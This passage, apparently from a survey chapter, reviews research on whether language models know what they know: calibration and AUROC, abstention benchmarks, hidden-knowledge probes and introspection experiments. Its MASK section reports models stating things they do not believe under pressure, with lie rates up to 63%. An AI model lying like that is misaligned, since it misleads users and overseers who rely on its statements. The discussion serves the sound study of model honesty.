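Confidences can have a low calibration error and still not help the examiner find mistakes. In this example, 680 of the 1,000 entries are right, so a model that gave every entry 68% confidence would have no calibration error, but its confidences wouldn't show which entries were wrong. The examiner also needs to know how well the confidences separate right entries from wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right entry has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidences score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.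 If we treat the entries within each group as tied, the table gives 0.64.

### Asking a model whether it knows

Much of the later work on this question starts from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that measured two probabilities. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to an answer it has proposed being true. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability it assigns, before proposing an answer, to answering the question correctly.

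P(True) worked fairly well for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. The answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. But the probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt included worked examples. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models. They judged an answer better when they were first shown several of their own attempts at the same question.

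The researchers had to train the model to produce P(IK). They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, for example, they trained the model on 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and ten labelled "don't know". On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. The AUROC was 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.61 on predicting the last word of a passage, where P(IK) was almost always low. Training on that task as well raised its AUROC to 0.85. So an examiner who finds that a model's confidence is calibrated on one subject can't assume that it will be calibrated on another.

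Newer models still have trouble with these forecasts. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked LLMs to predict whether they would succeed at tasks. All the models were overconfident, although most distinguished likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Even a good forecast doesn't show that a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, since an outsider can often tell that a question is hard.

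### Declining to answer

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested whether models decline questions they can't answer. The benchmark has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model can't search, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four categories, the two main scores are:

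- *Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)*
- *Hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)*

A right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so answering improves the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

The newest scores are far higher than those in the original 2025 paper, where the best was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page kept by the company that runs the benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with an index of 44, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. In an earlier ranking on the company's site, the leader had 33 and GPT-5.5 had 20. The table combines published scores with figures calculated from the two formulas, so some values are approximate.

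| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 43 |

Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, mainly because it knows more. On questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer about 73% of the time, compared with 49% for the older model. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Fable 5.1 fails on fewer questions, and those may be the ones where a wrong answer looks most plausible. Artificial Analysis also now labels the benchmark version 1.1, and the calculation for the newer models assumes that the formulas haven't changed. Even so, there is little sign that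 leading models have become better at declining to answer as they have learned more.

A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee a good inventory. The lowest on the current list is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters that probably declines most of the test. A model that declined every question would have an index of 0, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 paper. Readers of an inventory also need to know what share of its claims are wrong. On the benchmark, excluding partial answers, that share is about 56% for GPT-5 and 26% for Fable 5.1. The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard, so the share should be lower in an inventory of familiar subjects.

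### Familiar names and confident inventions

Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for what affects whether Google's Gemma 2 models decline to answer. They found some features that are active for names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active for unfamiliar names. The same features distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unfamiliar names, the model declined questions about well-known people. When they strengthened a feature for familiar names, it invented facts about people it would otherwise have said it didn't know.

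*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom it doesn't know. When Anthropic's researchers activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

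The suppression can also happen at the wrong time without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Apparently his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. The made-up spouse in GPTKB's entry for Jorge Cham could be the same kind of mistake. An examiner who wants confidence ratings should therefore ask for one on each triple, because a model can recognize the subject without knowing the fact.

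The interventions show that the models use these features. But the models are old and fairly small, and Anthropic's researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A different mechanism may determine when newer models decline to answer.

### Disagreement between tests for knowledge gaps

An examiner can look for gaps in a model's knowledge in several ways. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six of them on multiple-choice questions:

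- reading off the probability the model gives its answer
- asking for its confidence
- training a classifier on its activations
- asking it to reconsider its answer
- asking whether it needs more information
- adding "none of the above" to the options

Each method judges whether the model knows the answer to each question. Some pairs of methods agreed on only 7% of the questions, although the model, questions and wording were the same. Agreement can be this low even if both methods are picking up the same signal. Suppose one method accepts 950 of 1,000 questions as known and a stricter one accepts only 20. Even if those 20 are the ones the first method is surest about, the two agree only on the 20 that both accept and the 50 that both reject, which is 7%. Some methods apply a cut-off to a confidence score, and Zhao and colleagues found that the usual procedure for choosing the cut-off sometimes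 set it as high as 0.98 and sometimes as low as 0.01. The 7% is therefore better evidence of badly chosen cut-offs than of disagreement about which questions are hardest for the model.

A more worrying result came from comparing each method with itself after shuffling the answer options, which shouldn't change what a model knows. Asking Mistral 7B to reconsider its answers produced one set of gaps before the shuffle and another afterwards, and only 46% of the questions in either set were in both. A standard score for detecting gaps hardly moved under small changes like this one, so it hid the instability, much as the size of a GPTKB crawl hides how much its contents vary. Larger models did not always give more stable results.

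Some of this instability comes from the model, not the method. Mistral gave the same answer to only 53% of the questions that the method accepted both times. A method that evaluates a particular answer should give a different result if the answer changes. The models are also small and old, and questions without answer options might produce different results. Still, one method and one wording aren't enough evidence for an examiner to report that a model "doesn't know" something.

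### Answers a model never gives

So far, the tests have mostly looked for claims the model shouldn't have made. Omissions are harder to find because a missing entry could mean that the model lacks the fact or that it has it but didn't produce it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to tell these cases apart by checking whether a model ranks a correct answer above incorrect ones, even if it never gives that answer.

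To measure this, they take a question with a set of right and wrong candidate answers and a function *S* that scores each candidate using information from the model. The degree of knowledge, *K*, is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

*K = (pairs with S(right) > S(wrong)) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)*

If *K* is 1, every right answer outranks every wrong one, which Gekhman and colleagues call perfect knowledge. External scoring functions use only the probabilities a model assigns to its output, while internal ones can use its activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal function gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external one.

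One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of giving it | P(True) | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
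| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By the model's output probabilities, *Volvo* ranks above three of the wrong answers and *Volvo Buses* ranks above none, so *K* is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. However, it gives even *Volvo Buses* a probability below one half, so judging each candidate separately with a cutoff of one half would reject all of them. "Perfect knowledge" here means a perfect ranking, which is much weaker than being sure of the answer.

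The full experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three small models and added the right answer by hand if it never came up. On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external function, a relative increase such as from 0.50 to 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never gave it in 1,000 attempts.

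### Did the probe find knowledge or learn the task?

The researchers trained the probe on other questions and their correct answers, so the probe itself might have learned part of the task. To guard against this, they used a linear probe and removed training questions that overlapped with the test. Doubling the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made little difference, which suggests that the probe was not slowly learning facts from its examples. The probe also had to rank candidates for the same question, so it couldn't succeed just by recognizing easy questions.

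Even with these precautions, the probe may have learned shortcuts. The right answers in its training set matched the source data's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The answers the researchers added to the test by hand also used the source's wording, so the probe may have learned to prefer names written in that style. It could also have learned general patterns, such as that married people often share a surname. Gekhman and colleagues discuss the risks of other ways of training a probe but say they did not test whether those risks arise in their setup.

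A useful control would be a classifier that reads the same questions and candidate answers but has no access to the model's activations. If it ranked the answers nearly as well, most of the apparent knowledge would come from the text and the training examples, while a much worse ranking would strengthen the case for hidden knowledge. The experiment also used only one wording of each question, so a model that never gave a particular answer in 1,000 attempts might have given it if the question had been worded differently.

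Even real hidden knowledge would be hard to add to an inventory. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose the best of the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the right answer to the samples by hand, it rose to 32.0%. The probe can pick out many correct answers that the model did not generate, but only if someone supplies them.

### Ignorance or misreporting

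A false entry can also be something the model doesn't believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separate this from ignorance by finding out what a model believes before testing what it says under pressure. They define its belief as the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't encourage it to lie. They ask three times, and for yes-or-no questions they also ask two indirect ones. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

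A separate prompt then gives the model a reason to say something false, for example by asking for text that would serve someone's interests. Honesty is scored by comparing the model's statement with its belief, so a contradiction counts as a lie, but a refusal or an evasive reply does not. Accuracy is scored separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. One example concerns whether more than 5% of people in the United States were poor in 2020, when the true figure was 11.4%.

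| Belief | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

The model in the last row says something true but still lies, because it doesn't believe what it says. An examiner who checked only the statements would mark this model correct and would assume that the errors in the two middle rows had the same cause.

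Across about 27 models, models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Among the ten models with listed results, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Newer models have replaced all ten, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The automated scoring also agreed with human labels on only 86% of 150 sampled examples.

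If a model gives the same false answer whether or not it is under pressure, MASK records a mistaken belief, even if the model has the right information internally. This limitation matters for inventories. The benchmark also doesn't check whether a model intends to deceive anyone. Ren and colleagues built that intent into the scenarios, so "lie" describes a contradiction in a particular setting. An inventory request may not put a model under obvious pressure, but a developer's instructions can have a similar effect. If a developer tells a shopping assistant never to discuss competitors, it might say it knows nothing about them. This would look like a gap in its knowledge until somebody removed the instruction and asked again.

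### Checking a sample

An examiner who has an inventory of, say, 10,000 entries can't check them all. She can estimate how many are false as follows:

1. She fixes the model version, the instructions and the answer key, and switches search off.
2. She draws 400 entries at random, including both famous and obscure subjects, and keeps the model's original wording in case the program altered a fact when it merged names.
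3. Someone who can't see the model's confidence checks each entry against outside sources and marks it right, wrong or unsettled.
4. In a new conversation, she asks the model about each fact directly, without showing it the entry, and asks how confident it is. If it now gives a different answer to a wrong entry, the error may have been a slip. If it repeats the error, it probably has a stable false belief.
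5. She repeats the questions with different wording and reports which answers changed as well as the totals.

Suppose 300 entries are right, 60 are wrong and 40 are unsettled. Accuracy in the sample is then between 75% and 85%, depending on how many of the unsettled entries are right. Since she checked only 400 entries, she should allow about four more percentage points at either end for sampling error.

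To look for omissions, she draws 500 questions from an outside list and asks the model whether it knows the answer to each. The answers should preferably be hard to guess. Then she makes it answer every question, even those it said it couldn't. Suppose it claims to know 400 of the answers and gets 320 of those right, and says it doesn't know the other 100 but gets 25 of those right.

Shangbin Feng and colleagues give two scores for a result like this in *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024). Precision is the share of claimed gaps that are real, here 75/100, or 75%. Recall is the share of real gaps that the model reported. It failed on 75 of the claimed gaps and on 80 questions it claimed to know, so recall is 75/155, or 48%. A model could raise its recall to 100% by claiming to know nothing, so she should publish both figures.

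To examine the 25 false gaps more closely, she can ask those questions again without the developer's instructions, with different wording, and in the opposite direction, since a model may identify a married couple when asked about one spouse but not the other. If the model's weights are available, she can also use a probe to rank candidate answers to the 75 questions it failed, and compare the probe with a classifier that sees only the text. A high ranking for the right answer would be a reason to try more ways of asking, but she shouldn't add the fact to the inventory until the model can produce it.

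## Testing whether a self-report draws on the model's inner states

When a model reports that it doesn't know who founded a small company, an examiner can check the report by making the model answer anyway. If it fails, the report was correct, but it may have come either from a failed attempt to recall the founder or from a pattern learned in training, that people rarely know such things. A report based on that pattern will be wrong when the model knows an obscure company well. The examiner therefore needs to know whether a report depends on the state it describes, especially when she has no other way to check it.

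### Correct reports without introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model reported that it had brainstormed, pictured elephants on the savanna and read the poem aloud several times, though it had no means of reading aloud. It most likely imitated the many writers' accounts of their work in its training text. It would probably have written the same description whether or not any of it was accurate.

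A model can also infer the right answer from the conversation. Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The network never receives this setting, which affects only the final choice of token. Comșa and Shanahan set Gemini 1.0 Pro to a low temperature and asked it to estimate the setting. It correctly answered that the temperature was low, citing how consistent and focused its recent replies had been. At a high temperature, the same request produced a garbled reply with no accurate estimate.

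Comșa and Shanahan count the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature influenced the text and the text influenced the report. Others disagree, mainly because they define introspection differently.

### Three definitions

| Definition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link (Comșa and Shanahan) | The report is accurate, and the state it describes helped to cause it | A description of writing a poem that imitates human authors |
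| Advantage over an outsider (Song and colleagues) | The report is more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same computation or less | Learning your own temperature from a thermometer that anyone could read |
| Second-order representation (Singh and colleagues) | The report comes from a representation *of* the state, not just from the state | An alarm that goes off whenever activations are unusually large |

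*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. If she says she has a fever, her report is accurate and her body temperature helped to cause it, but nobody would call this introspection. The paper therefore requires privileged access, meaning that the model can make mistakes but must be more reliable than an outsider could be with the same amount of computation or less. The examiner gains nothing by asking the model about itself if another model could read the same conversation and give an equally good answer.

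Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. A model uses its activations to classify a film review as positive, but it isn't necessarily introspecting on them. They compare introspection to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. The alarm in the table might detect unusual activations very accurately without obtaining a description of them that it can act on.

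Singh and colleagues also say that what the model reports must not be recoverable from the input alone. Taken literally, this would rule out almost everything, since anyone with the network's weights and input could calculate its activations, apart from small rounding differences. The test therefore has to limit the outsider somehow, and the limit on computation that Song and colleagues propose is reasonable.

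Their definition is probably the most useful for someone checking an inventory, because she can use it to judge whether she would learn more by asking the model itself than by asking another model. The second-order definition matters more for deciding whether a model monitors itself, but it is harder to test because different mechanisms can produce identical reports.

### The temperature report with a control

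Song and colleagues repeated the temperature experiment on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two newer Gemini models. They asked each model for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). They ran each request three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting.

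In a second experiment, the models judged sentences that they or the other models had written at clearly low or high temperatures. They did no better on sentences they had just written than on another model's, and neither result was better than chance.

This counts against the example more than against the causal definition, which also requires accuracy. A model could in principle have had an advantage if it compared the words in its sentence with the probabilities it had given them, because a run of unlikely words would suggest a high temperature. Another model has different probabilities, so it couldn't make this comparison as well. None of the four models appears to have made the comparison.

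### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found better evidence of privileged access. They trained a model to predict features of its own answer to a prompt, such as the second character. They also trained another model on the first one's behaviour, so that both had the same facts to learn from. The first model still predicted its own behaviour better than the other did.

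Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. If it would answer "elephant" when asked to name a large animal, it can partly compute that answer and report that the second letter is *l*, whereas an outsider has to know the model's habits. This explanation fits the failures they found. For some properties, the models did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. These properties tended to involve long responses, which a model probably can't simulate in one pass through the network. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint would sway their answers, and the training brought no clear improvement on other tests of what models know about themselves.

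The result passes the outsider test, at least against the outsider that Binder and colleagues trained. Singh and colleagues argue that it fails their own test, because simulating an answer isn't the same as representing one's own state. For an inventory, self-simulation might help a model judge whether it can answer one short question, but it is much less likely to help it judge how many theorems it could list.

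*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reports a similar advantage in models without this training. In one of its four tasks, a model predicts the word at a given position, from first to tenth, in its own response. In another, it sees one of its responses and has to identify which of five similarly worded questions prompted it. Across the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

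They also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning first, what it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later choices than its immediate answers were. But the predictions may not draw on self-knowledge. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the prompt, which they think leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. A more careful analysis would by itself bring the model's answer closer to the one it reaches after reasoning.

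### Judgments about grammar and likely words

A more general problem with comparing models in this way is that a model may predict itself best even without privileged access, because it resembles itself more closely than any other model does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate the effect of privileged access from the effect of this similarity. They chose language because researchers can read a model's preferences from the probabilities it gives to sentences, without asking it anything.

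They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". The direct measure of a model's preference is

*ΔDirect = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)*

where *P* is the probability the model gives to the whole sentence. If the first sentence is ten times as probable, ΔDirect is about 2.3. The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English, 1 or 2, and measured how strongly it preferred each reply. They asked in both orders, since a model may simply favour the reply "1".

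Suppose a model gives 80% probability to "1" and 20% to "2" when the correct sentence comes first. Its preference for that sentence is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. When the correct sentence comes second, the model gives 60% to "1" and 40% to "2", so its preference for the correct sentence is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The average of the two preferences, 0.49, is the second measure, ΔMeta.

The experiment covered 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. All of them identified the grammatical sentence more often than chance on both measures, but the two measures agreed only weakly, at about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure, while larger ones did better when answering questions.

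To look for privileged access, the researchers kept 294 pairs on which some models disagreed. They correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some of the models were trained in the same way from different random starting weights. An invented example shows what different explanations would predict for the answers of one model, A.

| Whose probabilities? | Similarity to A's probabilities | Correlation if A reads its own probabilities, with errors | Correlation if A uses general knowledge of English |
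|---|---|---|---|
| A's own | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A's twin | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| An unrelated model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In the third column, each correlation is 0.20 multiplied by the similarity, because the other models' probabilities match A's answers only to the extent that they match A's own probabilities. In the last column, A's answers reflect something that all the models have learned about equally well, so it doesn't matter whose probabilities we use.

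A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of near-identical models, other models in its family, or versions of it that differed only in whether they had been through instruction training. The correlation with unrelated models was only about 0.03 lower, and no correlation was above 0.25. After adjusting for similarity between models, Song and colleagues found that the answers tracked the model's own probabilities slightly less well than expected.

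They looked for a boost in the model's correlation with itself beyond what similarity predicts. This criterion is arguably too strict, since the third column shows no such boost even though A is reading its own probabilities. But the actual pattern looks more like the last column, so this objection doesn't undermine their conclusion.

In a second experiment, models chose which of two words better continued a passage. The experiment used 1,000 passages each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The nonsense and random strings have no correct continuation, so general knowledge of English is little help, and a model that drew on its own probabilities should have stood out. No model stood out, including the largest.

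A stronger objection is that the questions were about English, not about the model. A linguist who calls a sentence ungrammatical isn't describing her own mind, and a model that answers from general knowledge of grammar hasn't misreported anything. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might behave differently. But the low agreement between the two measures still matters for an inventory. It suggests that the knowledge a model uses to write is partly separate from the knowledge it uses to answer questions about writing, so its answers are an uncertain guide to how it will write.

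### Reporting preferences that researchers planted

Another approach is to teach the model something it couldn't have learned from ordinary text. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices on behalf of fictional characters, using randomly generated weights for features such as price. The models saw the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, they gave weights that correlated with the real ones at about 0.5, rising to about 0.75 after further training in giving such reports.

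*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internals can be inspected. Each of its 100 characters has five weights between −100 and 100, which apply to features that run from 0 to 1. Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines that differ only in noise and price, and his weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price. A machine with noise 0.2 and price 0.8 scores −20 − 32 = −52, and one with noise 0.6 and price 0.1 scores −60 − 4 = −64, so he should choose the first.

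The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose according to the planted weights before it could accurately report its preferences. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the planted weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. By step 3,000 these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller models learned to choose almost as well but didn't learn to report accurately, and two ended with negative correlations that the researchers can't explain.

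The difference seems to depend partly on where the network stores the preferences. In the accurate reporter, they had moved five or six layers earlier. A 14-billion-parameter model also gave better reports when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The researchers suggest that the information has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that verbalize it.

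Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 accurate reporters with 32 inaccurate ones that made similar choices. For each model, they estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. This is evidence that the same process produces both the choices and the accurate reports, which is what the causal definition requires. The comparison doesn't depend on understanding what a report says. But the two groups' similarity scores overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model's report is wrong.

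The experiment doesn't show that a model knows its own weights better than an outsider could. The researchers recovered each model's actual weights from 16 choices with a simple regression, but averaged 24 answers to get its reported weights. The reports may also be stored facts about Gregor Samsa rather than observations of a decision in progress, since the model made its choices in separate conversations. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's team accepted a similar possibility. This is a serious limitation for studying self-monitoring, but less so for an inventory, which is meant to list stored facts.

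### Predicting labels computed from activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can report their activations. They recorded a model's activations as it read short sentences describing actions, some morally wrong and some not. A probe converted the activations into a score, and the researchers labelled each sentence by whether its score was high or low. They then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. The model did better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

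The labels come from the model's activations, but they may also be predictable from what the sentences mean. The researchers trained the probe to separate right from wrong, so it will probably label "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" differently from the same sentence with *loved* in place of *hated*. A model can learn this pattern from the examples without drawing on its activations.

Singh and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. First, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, so its scores still came from the model's activations but no longer followed right and wrong. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label. This shows that the earlier success depended on the sentences' meaning, although the model may also have needed more examples to find such an arbitrary pattern.

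Their second control used a version of the task in which the labels follow the direction along which the activations vary most. They trained simple classifiers on the average of the vectors the model assigns to a sentence's tokens before processing them. This average reflects roughly which words are in the sentence but not their order. With the same number of examples, the classifiers matched or beat the model, so the original experiment doesn't demonstrate privileged access.

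The same control works on a test closer to reports of knowledge. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that contradicted a fact they had learned in training, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each answer, sorted the measurements into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group each measurement fell into. Singh and colleagues gave classifiers only two names, such as *France* and *Rome*, without the prompt that created the conflict.

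| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, contradicting answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, contradicting answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier given the subject and the contradicting answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier given both answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up on how common a name is, since models tend to hold on to well-known facts. The comparison may favour the classifiers, which could learn from 450 examples while the models saw only 30. Still, a predictor with no information about the conflict could do about as well as the model that was in it. An examiner could use this control on claims such as "I know this fact" by training a classifier to predict them from the names alone.

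### Changing activations without changing the text

Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When asked to imitate one of the two labels, a model wrote sentences that moved its activations in the right direction. But the content of the sentences could explain this shift, because writing a kind sentence produces activations typical of kind sentences.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed this explanation in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by making the model repeat a fixed sentence. After each repetition, a probe scored the model's activations from 0 to 100, for example for positive sentiment, and the model received the score and an instruction to raise it. The activations can change even though the sentence doesn't, because they also depend on the earlier conversation. The method follows experiments in which people try to enlarge an on-screen circle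 whose size depends on their brain activity, without being told which patterns of activity enlarge it.

The researchers tested four Llama and Qwen models for 50 turns per sentence. Each session rewarded one direction, rewarded the opposite direction, or gave random scores. In the sentiment test, measured at the middle layer, positivity rose in all three conditions, so the rise alone wasn't evidence of control. Across all the tests, some differences were statistically significant but small and inconsistent between models and datasets.

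The design meets a strict form of the outsider requirement, since nobody who reads the conversation can tell what the score measures. But the models didn't reliably succeed, which may be partly because the probes averaged only 73% accuracy. The experiment also tests control rather than reporting, and a model might be able to report a state that it can't change.

### Ratings on a scale from 0 to 9

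Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, used the causal definition to test whether models can rate their own states, such as interest. They generated 40 ten-turn conversations with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate from 0 to 9 how interested, happy, focused or impulsive it was. They then compared the rating with a probe's score for the previous reply.

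The plain ratings were nearly useless because the model kept giving the same few numbers. The researchers therefore averaged all ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives 60% to "7" and 40% to "8", it will print 7, but its average rating is 7.4. These averages had rank correlations with the probe scores of 0.76 for interest, 0.68 for wellbeing, 0.51 for impulsivity and 0.40 for focus. Random directions in the activations gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.17. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction also moved the ratings the expected way, as the causal definition requires.

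The correlations don't show that the model has privileged access to its inner states. A reader might guess both the rating and the probe score by noticing that a conversation about job negotiations is livelier than one about meal planning. Comparing the model's ratings with another model's ratings of the same conversations would help settle whether it has such access. The method may still be useful for inventories, since a stated confidence of "90%" discards the same kind of detail as a printed rating of 7.

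### Training models to report their own processing

Models get no direct feedback on their internal states during ordinary training, so their poor reports may partly reflect a lack of practice. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what interpretability tools would find inside a network. As Atkinson and colleagues describe the result, a model needs far fewer examples to learn to explain itself than to learn to explain a different model. This advantage over outsiders is measured in examples rather than computation, and it may again come partly from the similarity between the explainer and the model it explains. In two of the three tasks, the researchers fed the states to be explained back into the model as input, which is closer to decoding a message than to noticing a state.

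Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report states that arise in ordinary use, unlike the states researchers plant through concept injection. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are. The comparable fact in many current LLMs is which experts process a token. Experts are small networks within each layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Geiping asked questions such as which expert ranked highest at layer 17 for the word *cat*. The text of the conversation doesn't contain the answer, and in a model with 256 experts per layer, a random guess is right 0.4% of the time.

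A model could still learn which expert usually handles *cat*, so Geiping gave less weight in training to answers that a lookup table would get right. Training also changes the routing, so he computed each correct answer from the current model rather than from a saved list. The models learned to report most of the states he tried, including their next-most-likely words and how uncertain a prediction was. They did not learn to report how the router divided its weight between experts. When training had changed the correct answer for a token, the models mostly gave the new one.

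The most demanding test used near-ties between two experts, where tiny rounding differences can send a token to one expert when the computer processes a text alone and to the other when it processes several texts together. The text is the same in both cases, so only the internal state can reveal which expert was used. The models usually named one of the two experts but could only guess which the router had chosen. When Geiping deliberately changed the routing, their accuracy was above chance unless he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore seem to depend partly on the model's state, which is some support for the causal definition, but they don't follow its smallest changes. Geiping doesn't claim to have shown a second-order representation, and he prefers not to call the ability introspection.

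A model trained to report its internal states can still report one correctly without using it, perhaps because something else in the network happens to match it. Researchers call this causal bypass. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) addresses the problem by training models on simple internal signals, where researchers can more easily verify what causes a report. The paper leaves open whether models have privileged access to their states before such training. It suggests testing for this by training a different model to predict the first model's reports and seeing whether it does as well.

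## Testing reports of states planted in the model

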